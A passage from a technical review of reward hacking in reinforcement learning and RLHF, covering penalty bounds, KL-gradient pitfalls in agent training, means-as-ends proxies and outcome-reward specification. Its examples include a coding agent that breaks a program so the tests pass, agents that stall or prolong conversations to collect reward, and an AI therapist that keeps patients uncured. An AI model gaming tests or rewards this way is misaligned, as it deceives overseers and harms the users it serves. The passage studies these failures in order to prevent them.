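A weaker correlation gives a weaker guarantee despite the factor $1/r$, because the proxy gain, measured in standard deviations, can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The bound is positive only if the gain is more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of this maximum, which is 44% when $r = 0.9$ and 87% when $r = 0.5$. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct bandits in which some policy improves both rewards even though the bound is never positive. So while a positive bound rules out reward hacking, a negative one doesn't show that it has occurred.

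Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculated the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. They found that the true gain $g$ is at least

$$rp-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}.$$

Algebra shows that this bound is positive in exactly the same cases as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound and is never lower. The table applies both bounds to the three-completion example, in the original units of reward.

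| New policy | Proxy gain | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Liu, Sun and Zheng's bound | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the middle completion | 0.33 | −0.35 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Always the best completion | 1.33 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1.67 |

### Why the penalties coincide for a single reply

In a bandit, the occupancy measure is $\mu_\pi(x,y)=\rho(x)\pi(y\mid x)$. When we divide one policy's occupancy measure by another's, the prompt probabilities cancel:

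$$\frac{\mu_\pi(x,y)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(x,y)}=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

KL and chi-squared are both *f-divergences*, which depend on two distributions only through such ratios, averaged over one of the distributions. For any f-divergence, the divergence between occupancy measures therefore equals the divergence between action distributions, averaged over prompts. A designer who wants the guarantee of Theorem 5.1 in single-turn RLHF can calculate the penalty from completion probabilities.

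For KL, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar result when each token counts as a separate action. They assume the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state, as when the state is the text so far. The KL divergence between occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences at each token. So this penalty is the same whether we treat writing a completion as one decision or as many.

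### A counterexample with four states

Laidlaw and colleagues' Theorem A.5 shows that action penalties do not always prevent reward hacking. It covers any penalty that increases with an f-divergence between action distributions, averaged with discounting over the steps of an episode. For any such penalty and any correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy scores higher than the reference policy on the penalised objective but has a lower true return.

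The environment has four states. Suppose they describe a program that a coding agent is working on. The true reward is 1 at each step if the program works and −1 if it doesn't, while the proxy is 1 if the tests pass and −1 if they fail. The table uses a correlation of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9.

| State | Program | Tests | Chance of starting there | Share of visits, reference policy | Share of visits, new policy |
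|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | Pass | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | Broken | Fail | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | Works | Fail | 0.2375 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| 4 | Broken | Pass | 0.0125 | 0.125 | 0.165 |

The agent's choices matter only in state 3. At each step there, it can leave the program alone or make an edit that breaks the program but makes the tests pass. The edit leads to state 4, which the agent can never leave. The reference policy makes the edit with probability 10% at each step, and the new policy with probability 20%.

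This change lowers the true return from 0 to −0.080 and raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.080. The average KL divergence per step is 0.0038, so the penalty coefficient would have to be above 21 for the penalty to outweigh the gain in proxy return. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy makes the edit 1% of the time and the new policy 2%. The true return falls slightly further, to −0.083, but the average KL divergence drops to 0.0003, so the coefficient would have to be above 250. For any fixed coefficient, the penalty becomes too small to outweigh the gain once the discount factor is close enough to 1.

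The change does affect the occupancy measure. The chi-squared divergence between the two distributions of visited states is 0.026 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.028 at 0.99. At 0.9, Theorem 5.1 gives a lower bound of −0.118 on the change in true return, so it correctly does not guarantee an improvement. Liu, Sun and Zheng's bound is −0.080, which equals the actual change.

### Average and total KL divergence

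The paper doesn't analyse which features of the counterexample make the action penalty fail, but we can infer them from its numbers. An episode effectively lasts about 10 steps at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99. The agent in state 3 faces the same choice at every step, so in a longer episode a smaller change in each choice can have the same overall effect. The agent also cannot repair the program, so the damage lasts. In a bandit, the episode would end with the edit, so there would be no later steps for it to affect.

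The KL penalty becomes tiny because it is an average over steps. The sum of the discounted KL divergences is 0.038 nats at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.033 at 0.99, and it approaches 0.032 as the factor approaches 1. Under a limit on the total KL divergence per episode, these changes would therefore count as about equally large.

Whether a fixed penalty coefficient on the total would also work depends on how the reward grows with the length of the episode. In the counterexample, the agent receives a reward at every step, so its total proxy gain rises from 0.8 to 8.3 and outgrows the KL penalty. This would not happen if the total reward available in an episode were fixed, as when the agent receives a single score at the end. With the proxy gain kept at about 0.08, a coefficient of 2.6 would be enough to remove any net gain from doubling the edit rate at both discount factors. A small enough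 increase would still produce a net gain, because the proxy gain is proportional to the increase while the KL divergence is proportional to its square. This limitation applies to bandits too, and the square root in Theorem 5.1 avoids it.

### Agents that remember the whole conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues expected action and occupancy penalties to differ once developers trained language models over many turns. For KL penalties, whether they differ depends on what counts as a state. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), like Jiang and colleagues, treats the interaction history as the state. As in token-by-token generation, the two KL penalties are then equal, even when customers and tools reply randomly, although Laidlaw and colleagues' proof assumes a deterministic environment.

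To see this, write out the occupancy measure of a history $s_t$ followed by action $a_t$:

$$\mu_\pi(s_t,a_t)=(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}\rho(x_1)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1}P(x_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i).$$

The reference policy's occupancy measure has the same starting and reply probabilities, so these cancel in the ratio. The logarithm of the ratio is the sum of $\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)$ over the turns so far. The difference at turn $i$ appears in the ratio for every later turn as well, and the weights of these turns add up to $\gamma^{i-1}$. Averaging over conversations gives

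$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

A penalty on the total KL divergence of the agent's actions is therefore also an occupancy penalty. It also limits changes in anything that depends on the history, such as the contents of a database, because discarding information can't increase a KL divergence. In the four-state example with a discount factor of 0.9, the KL divergence between the two policies' state-action visits is 0.017, below the total of 0.038 for their actions.

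This leads to a guarantee similar to Theorem 5.1 when rewards are bounded. Suppose $\tilde Z-rZ$ varies within a range of width $B$, and let $K$ be the total KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average of $\tilde Z-rZ$ to $B\sqrt{K/2}$, which can replace the chi-squared term in the theorem. An action penalty can therefore work in this setting if trainers add up the KL divergence over the episode and use its square root. The counterexample doesn't rule this out, because its penalty averages over steps. The guarantee doesn't cover the heavy-tailed rewards for which KL penalties fail in Kwa and colleagues' analysis.

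Chi-squared penalties become very strict when the state is the full history. Theorem 5.1 also applies to whole conversations and their total rewards, since its proof works for any two distributions. In the earlier ten-turn example, where coverage multiplied to 1,024, the chi-squared divergence is 1,023. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy would have to improve by 14 standard deviations before the bound became positive, compared with 0.44 for a single turn. A designer can reduce the divergence by comparing only the features that affect the rewards, such as the final state of the database, but must then estimate how often each policy produces them.

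### KL penalties in agent training

Developers of language-model agents differ widely in how they handle the KL penalty. Many use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training" and includes a KL penalty in the objective. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) also keeps a KL penalty towards the reference model.

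*CacheRL* (2026), which trains agents on stored tool results, uses a fairly strong penalty, with a coefficient of 0.15. Like *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), it updates the model only on tokens the model wrote, not on text returned by tools. This fits the calculation above, where the probabilities of the environment's replies cancel.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model whose developers combined reasoning, agent and alignment training in a single stage. Their GRPO objective divides both the reward term and the KL penalty by the number of tokens in the output, so reward and total KL divergence keep the same relative weight within an episode. The averaging that fails in the counterexample applies only to the penalty. Dividing both terms does give long episodes less influence on each update.

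**Responsibility for later changes.** A more important difference lies in how training calculates the gradient of the penalty. An early action can lead to states in which the trained model behaves very differently from the reference model. A true penalty on total KL divergence discourages that early action as well as the later ones. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, compare this with the token-level penalty popularised by GRPO. Let $\rho_n$ be the log-probability of token $n$ under the trained policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy. The two gradients are

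$$\text{total: } \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_n\Big(\sum_{m\ge n}\rho_m\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_n)\Big],\qquad \text{token-level: } \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_n\rho_n\,\nabla\log\pi(y_n)\Big].$$

The token-level penalty keeps each choice close to the reference policy but doesn't account for the states that choice leads to. It therefore doesn't fully penalise changes in the occupancy measure, even when the state is the full history.

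InstructGPT avoided this problem by subtracting the KL penalty from the reward. Some agent training uses a similar approach. *VAGEN* (2025), which trains agents that can process images, includes a KL penalty in each token's reward, so its estimate of an action's value can reflect later divergence. *Advantage Matching* (2026) defines its objective using the discounted sum of log-probability differences over the whole episode.

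Researchers disagree about which version trains better models. Zhang and Ba recommend the token-level penalty for reasoning and agents, because the outputs are long and the rewards are reliable. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. The correct gradient for total KL divergence gave better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training set. Neither comparison used a deliberately faulty reward, and Zhang and Ba's argument assumes reliable rewards, so it doesn't cover the unreliable ones that make reward hacking a concern.

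Some code doesn't apply the intended penalty at all because of an implementation error. Shah and colleagues show that if trainers add the log-probability difference directly to the loss, the gradient of that term averages to zero. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) confirmed in training runs with an 8-billion-parameter model that an incorrect estimate of this kind does not enforce the penalty.

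GRPO's usual formula, K3, has a different problem. Its gradient is that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which averages over the reference policy's outputs and so gives little weight to outputs that the reference policy rarely writes. Suppose a trained policy writes a certain reply 1% of the time, the reference policy writes it once in 10 billion times, and the policies otherwise agree. The intended KL divergence is 0.17 nats, but the reversed divergence is 0.01. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected K3 to give the intended gradient for each token.

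Some methods use a reference policy that changes during training. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, measures the KL divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch of attempts. Zhang and Ba instead measure it from a moving average of past versions of the model. This change and a more precise estimate of the KL divergence together raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, from 29.7% with ordinary GRPO to 45.8%.

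A moving reference policy limits how quickly a model changes, but not how far it can eventually move from the original model. For example, suppose each of 100 updates shifts a normal distribution by the same amount in the same direction, with a KL divergence of 0.001 nats per update. The KL divergence from the original distribution is then 10 nats, because it grows with the square of the distance between the means.

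Other developers weaken or drop the penalty. *DeepTool* (2026) sets its coefficient to zero. *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) omits it to simplify training, citing earlier work suggesting that models adapt more freely to the required format and rewards without it. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers adjust the penalty for each type of task and report that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. These choices may be reasonable when the reward is accurate, but when it is inaccurate, nothing keeps the divergence small enough for a useful guarantee.

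### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in four simulated control tasks and in RLHF. Each task had a plausible but flawed proxy. In traffic control, for example, the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles and the true reward favoured short journeys. Without a penalty, the trained car stopped on a slip road and blocked the cars behind it, which kept motorway traffic moving fast.

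Laidlaw and colleagues' method, *occupancy-regularized policy optimization* (ORPO), estimates the occupancy penalty by training a classifier to distinguish state-action pairs visited by the current policy from those visited by the reference policy. A perfectly trained classifier outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. An agent whose state is its full history would not need a classifier, because it could calculate this ratio from the probabilities of its own actions.

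The table gives the median true return over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher returns are better. The occupancy penalty covers both states and actions.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
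| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as action |

The glucose task resembles the four-state counterexample. An agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin over the patient's health. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action distribution, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. Neither action penalty improved on the reference policy. An occupancy penalty using KL reached −48.9, almost as good as the chi-squared occupancy penalty, so most of the benefit in this task came from penalising changes in visited states rather than from the choice of divergence.

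The RLHF results are less striking. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on scores from a 70-million-parameter reward model, and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of true reward. They found that policies could hack this larger reward model too, given enough optimisation. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the trained model's responses beat the reference model's 52.8% of the time in the median chi-squared run and 51.5% in the median KL run.

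The main advantage of chi-squared in RLHF was reliability. Its five runs had win rates between 52.0% and 54.0%, whereas one KL run had a win rate of only 11.9%. Chi-squared also beat the reference policy's score with five of the nine coefficients tested, while KL did so with only two. However, the KL loss used the K3 formula. If the code differentiated it in the usual way, training followed the reversed KL divergence, which penalizes rare replies less. The comparison may therefore understate how well a correctly implemented KL penalty would work.

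The choice of coefficients also favours every penalty in the table. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that Laidlaw and colleagues selected them using the true reward, which a designer would not have. They also found that ORPO trained its classifier too little, so policies still visited some states and actions that the reference policy never did. Training the classifier for longer greatly reduced these visits.

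Liu, Sun and Zheng's method optimises their worst-case bound directly. It achieved higher worst-case returns than ORPO in these environments, partly because it trains for the same quantity. But it requires a value for the correlation $r$, and they know of no principled way to choose one when the true reward is unknown.

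## Mistaking a means for an end (Marklund and colleagues, 2025)

The earlier theorems apply to many kinds of faulty proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, examined one kind, a proxy that rewards a means to an end as an end in itself. A chess player who wants to win protects the queen only because keeping it helps them win. Similarly, having the order number in a support case has value but earns no true reward, so a proxy that rewards the agent for having it treats a means as an end.

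### A proxy that mixes reward with value

Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited run, without discounting. Let $r_*$ be the best achievable average. The value $V_*(s)$ is the total amount by which an optimal agent's rewards from state $s$ onward are expected to exceed $r_*$ per step. A proxy $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if

$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s), \qquad c > 0,\quad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

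The constants $c$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the proxy, so they don't change how it ranks policies. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation.

Their example has three states. The paper describes them abstractly, but we can think of a sales agent:

- In the *common state*, the agent has no interested customer and earns 0. It can stay there or try to move on, which succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$.
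- At the *instrumental goal*, the agent is talking to an interested customer, at a cost of 1 per step. It can keep talking or move on to the sale, which always succeeds.
- At the *terminal goal*, the agent makes a sale worth $M$ and then returns to the common state.

The best policy always tries to move on. With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/50$, it spends an average of 50 steps looking for a customer, one step talking and one step selling. It earns 19 over these 52 steps, or about 0.37 per step. The worst policy finds a customer and talks forever, so it earns an average of −1 per step.

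Now suppose the proxy gives 1 for talking to a customer and is otherwise correct. Repeating the sales cycle earns 21 proxy points every 52 steps, or about 0.40 per step, while talking forever earns 1 per step. Talking forever therefore maximizes the average proxy reward, although its average true reward is the lowest of any policy. The same happens with any proxy reward for talking above about 0.39, which is only 2% of the reward for a sale.

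| State | True reward | Value, compared with the common state | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.3 | 1 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.6 | 20 |

The instrumental goal is one step away from the terminal goal, so it has almost the same value, and mixing even a little value into the proxy raises the instrumental goal's score a lot. With these numbers, talking forever is the best policy under the proxy if the degree of conflation is above 0.072, and the proxy in the table has a degree of about 0.10. The threshold is roughly $\varepsilon + 1/M$, so it falls to about 0.002 when $M = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}000$.

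Theorem 1 generalises this example. For any fixed minimum degree of conflation $\beta_*$, if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1. The proof assumes $\varepsilon < \beta_*/3$ and $M > 9/\beta_*^2$. With $\beta_* = 0.1$, $M$ must be above 900, so the proof doesn't cover $M = 20$, but the direct calculation shows the same failure.

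Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make the environment so sensitive. The agent cannot return often to the high-reward state, and it can remain in a state that has high value but low reward.

### Good choices that produce a bad reward

This kind of proxy can arise even when people's choices are all sensible. Theorem 2 concerns learning rewards from people's comparisons between short pieces of behaviour. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) provides the theorem's model of human choice, in which people consider both the rewards in each piece and the value of the state in which it ends. But the learner makes the usual assumption that people consider only the rewards.

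Suppose each comparison is between two transitions from the same state $s_0$, one to $s_1$ and the other to $s_1'$. The reward of $s_0$ cancels, so the log-odds that a person prefers the first transition are $V_*(s_1) - V_*(s_1')$. The learner models these log-odds as $\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1')$. If the data are unlimited and a chain of comparisons links all the states, the fitted reward must equal the value function plus a constant.

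In the sales example, a person would almost always choose finding a customer over not finding one. They would choose making the sale over more talking about 80% of the time, because the difference in value is 1.37. An agent that always took the preferred transition would follow the best policy. But the fitted reward is 18.3 for talking and 19.6 for selling, so talking forever averages 18.3 per step, while repeating the sales cycle averages only 0.73. An agent that maximises average fitted reward would therefore choose talking forever over repeating the sales cycle.

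Theorem 3 proves that this always happens in the three-state example if

$$M > \frac{1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1/50$, the theorem requires a sale to be worth more than about 1.02. The agent should pursue a sale only if it is worth more than 1, so the theorem covers nearly every case in which the agent should be selling.

### One reply or several

The paper doesn't treat the bandit separately, but the same reasoning shows why the problem disappears there. When the episode ends after one completion, the model should maximise a rating that includes the expected consequences. If a rater prefers a request for the order number to a guess about the refund, the model should learn to make the request. The rating has to be based on a realistic forecast of what happens next, but no later rating counts the same consequences again. For this reason, some multi-turn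 training methods deliberately use value as a single-turn reward.

The error appears when trainers add up such ratings over several turns. Suppose a rater scores each message by the chance that the case will end well. One approach always takes two turns and succeeds 90% of the time, while another always takes five turns and succeeds 60% of the time. The first score is correctly higher for the short approach, at 0.9 against 0.6. If the forecasts are accurate, each approach's later scores have the same average as its first. Adding them therefore counts the same expected success once per turn, which makes the expected total higher for the long approach, at 3.0 against 1.8.

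Real conversations end, unlike the run in the theorem, and this changes the failure. Suppose the sales agent already has an interested customer, the sale ends the episode, and the proxy reward is 1 for each step of talking and 20 for the sale.

- **The customer may leave.** If the customer leaves with probability $q$ after each step, talking for as long as possible earns $1/q$ on average, and selling at the first opportunity earns $1 + 20(1-q)$. These are equal at $q = 0.05$. The agent therefore stalls if the customer is less likely than that to leave, and sells promptly otherwise.
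- **The episode has a fixed limit.** With a known limit of 30 steps, the agent maximises the proxy by talking for 29 steps and selling on the last. Its true total is −9, compared with 19 if it had sold straight away.

Marklund and colleagues cite a similar failure in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and completing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward.

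Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical conversational example in which an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, who practise resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the proxy rewards each short period of resistance, the therapist can get more reward by repeating short exercises than by curing the patient, because a cured patient stops coming. They also suggest that a proxy that rewards steps towards shutting down could encourage an agent to stay on and keep taking such steps.

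These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show how common it is. Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also expect their definition to be too restrictive for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### A different constant for each history

Comparisons have a related weakness even if people judge only immediate reward. Comparisons between completions to the same prompt determine only the differences between their scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, leaves the comparisons unchanged. The earlier bandit result showed that such constants don't change which policy is optimal in single-turn training, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that this remains true with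 a KL penalty.

Over many turns, the prompt becomes a history that the agent's earlier actions helped create. Suppose, in an example not from these papers, that a clear opening message leads the customer to send the order number, while a vague one confuses them. Neither opening earns reward itself.

| History | Reply | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number sent | Good | 3 | 3 |
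| Order number sent | Poor | 1 | 1 |
| Customer confused | Good | 1 | 5 |
| Customer confused | Poor | −1 | 3 |

The learned reward adds 4 to both replies in the second history, so it predicts every comparison within a history correctly. If the histories come from a dataset, optimising the learned reward produces the good reply in each. The clear opening has a true total of 3 and the vague one has 1, but their learned totals are 3 and 5. If the agent chooses the opening, it therefore learns to confuse the customer and then give a good reply.

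Real reward models do give very different average scores to different prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lay between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. For six reward models on one dataset, the share was between 34% and 64%, while for human ratings of the same responses it was about zero. Comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt leaves that prompt's average score undetermined, but this can't be the whole explanation, because only three of the six models learned from pairs and the other three learned from ratings.

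Some of these differences are useful. On another dataset, where human ratings did vary between prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the reward models to select the best 30% of responses across all prompts. When they first subtracted each prompt's estimated average score, the mean human rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The experiment tested data selection, so it doesn't show how often an agent would exploit the differences.

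They also trained small reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. The models with correct targets selected responses rated about 0.1 points higher, even though they were slightly less accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt. Absolute ratings can therefore help determine the constants. But if the ratings include expected consequences, the constants will reflect the value of each history, and adding up the scores will again reward the agent for staying in valuable states.

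In single-turn training, all the attempts in a group share a prompt, so GRPO removes the constants when it compares each attempt with the group average. In a multi-turn task, the attempts share only their starting point, so constants from later histories can still affect which attempts the algorithm reinforces.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Differences between histories are harmless if they cancel over the conversation. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that potential-based shaping guarantees this. It adds a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ must be zero once the episode ends. In the discounted sum of the bonuses, each intermediate $\Phi$ is added once and subtracted once. This leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the policy can't affect because it doesn't choose the starting state.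 Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus of another form changes the optimal policy in some environment.

With $\gamma = 0$, the bonus is $-\Phi(s)$, the prompt-dependent constant that is harmless in the bandit. With $\gamma > 0$, the extra 4 points in the confused history would be harmless only if the learned reward also subtracted $4\gamma$ for the opening that led there. Comparing replies within each history does not train the reward model to make this subtraction.

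Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the difference with a bicycle that should reach a goal. Each step has a reward of $-1$, and the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. Going forward and then back earns $2 - 1 = 1$, so the bicycle can collect reward forever without arriving. This problem occurred in an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point. If the added reward instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, each step back also subtracts 3. The round trip then earns $-2$, as it did originally.

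Potential-based shaping also gives a safe way to use value in the sales example. If the proxy adds the change in value at each step to the true reward, continuing to talk earns no bonus because the value doesn't change. Talking forever still averages −1, and repeating the sales cycle still averages 0.37.

### When the learned reward is an advantage

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion than Marklund and colleagues from a similar model of human choice. They assume that people judge behaviour by its *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. If a learner instead assumes that people judge by reward, it learns the *optimal advantage*, which is the value of taking an action minus the value of acting optimally in that state. The best action in each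 state has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so an agent gains nothing by delaying.

If transitions are deterministic, the two models of human choice predict the same preferences between pieces of behaviour that start in the same state, because their scores differ only by the value of that state, which cancels. A reward that produces the best policy and one that produces the worst can therefore fit the same comparisons. Marklund and colleagues' learner has to assign each reward to a single state, so it can't subtract the value of the previous state and ends up with the reward that produces the worst policy.

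In the sales example, continuing to talk has an advantage of −1.37 and moving on to the sale has an advantage of 0. Adding 2 to both advantages wouldn't change how they compare, but talking forever would then earn 0.63 points per step, while the sales cycle would earn 2 points every 52 steps, or 0.04 per step.

Knox and colleagues found that adding the same constant to every score can matter, because it can make continuing an episode look better or worse than ending it. In 90 small grid environments, they compared two ways of using a learned advantage as a score: choosing the highest-scoring action at each step and maximising the total score. The methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, they correctly predicted the better method based on whether the agent could return to the same state with a positive total score and whether the best policy ended the episode.

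Their analysis also gives a reason for training chatbots one reply at a time, even though conversations have many turns. If raters judge replies by regret, the highest-scoring reply at each turn is also the best one for the whole conversation. This doesn't justify adding up the scores unless the constants are right.

### Comparing whole conversations

Trainers can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking people to compare complete conversations, because there is no later reward to anticipate. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied unlimited comparisons of complete episodes, assuming that the difference in total reward determines the log-odds of each choice. Such comparisons determine everything about the reward except potential-based shaping that has the same potential in every starting state,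 and the rewards for transitions that can never occur. Neither affects which policy is best in that environment.

Methods that skip the reward model need a further change. DPO relies on a normalising term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two completions share a prompt. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) points out that the term doesn't cancel over several turns, because the two conversations pass through different states.

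Long conversations are also harder for people to compare. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an alternative that keeps the comparisons short and fits two functions, one for reward and one for anticipated value. Marklund and Van Roy proved that a learner can recover people's goals this way even if those people's beliefs about the future are wrong, as long as they choose as the model assumes.

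## How much a designer must specify when outcomes are rewarded (Marklund and colleagues, 2026)

When people compare complete conversations, the learned reward no longer conflates means with ends, but it must still rank every possible outcome of a conversation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences such a reward must contain to be safe. The bound is a few bits for a single prompt in a bandit, but it can be enormous when the designer doesn't know what the agent will be able to bring about.

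### Outcome rewards and action rewards

Marklund and colleagues call a reward *consequentialist* if it depends only on the outcome, and *deontological* if it evaluates the agent's actions directly, as in training a model to imitate people. In customer support, a reward for the correct final state of the database is consequentialist, while a rater's score for the wording of a message is deontological. Outcome rewards let a designer ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. They also leave the agent free to use methods the designer never considered.

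The model has four parts:

- an environment $\rho^*$, which gives the probability $\rho^*(o\mid\pi)$ of each outcome $o$ under each policy $\pi$;
- a true reward $r^*(o)$ between −1 and 1;
- a proxy reward $\hat r(o)$, which the designer writes without knowing the environment;
- an agent that knows the environment exactly and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

An outcome can be the entire record of an episode, so the model covers multi-turn training without representing each turn separately. The environment and the true reward are random, and all values below are averages over them.

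### What counts as a catastrophe

The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. *Contemporary value*, $V_0$, is the best average true reward of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there. *Primordial value*, $\bar V$, is the best average true reward of an agent that knows the environment but optimises a reward chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. A robot with such an agent in control would skilfully rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

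Here is an example that is not from the paper. Suppose an agent can bring about 10,000 outcomes, of which 100 are safe and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. Suppose also that 99% of policies accomplish nothing and lead to the same safe outcome. A random policy is then safe at least 99% of the time. An agent that optimises an unrelated reward brings about whichever outcome scores highest on that reward, which is safe only 1% of the time.

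Performance is catastrophic if the average true reward is below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$. The threshold can be anywhere from $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ to $V_0$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the unrelated reward.

### The bound

The *mutual information* $I(r^*;\hat r)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. If the designer conveys their preferences in a message of $k$ bits, the mutual information cannot exceed $k$. A person's choice between two outcomes adds at most one bit.

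The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy can produce it. Let $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ be its average over possible environments. Theorem 1 concerns an agent whose average true reward is at least $V^\dagger$. It assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are also independent of what is attainable. Then

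$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,b\big),\qquad b=\bar V+\bar\sigma/2.$$

Here $d(p\|q)$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$:

$$d(p\|q)=p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

If rewards are never negative, the proof also works with $b=\bar V$.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline $b$ of 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. That means at least 2.3 million comparisons if people's choices are the only source of information, almost eight times as many as in the largest data set that Aouad and colleagues used. (Anything a reward model has already learned about preferences from ordinary text also counts towards the total.)

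The KL term changes slowly. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises it only to 9.0 bits, and keeping the original baseline and raising the threshold to 0.99 gives 6.5 bits. Attainability therefore affects the result much more than the KL term does.

### Why the designer pays for every contingency

Marklund and colleagues first prove a special case in which every policy leads to a single outcome with certainty. Each outcome is safe with probability $p_{\text{safe}}$, and is worth 1 if safe and 0 otherwise. Each is attainable with probability $1/L$, where $L$ is a whole number.

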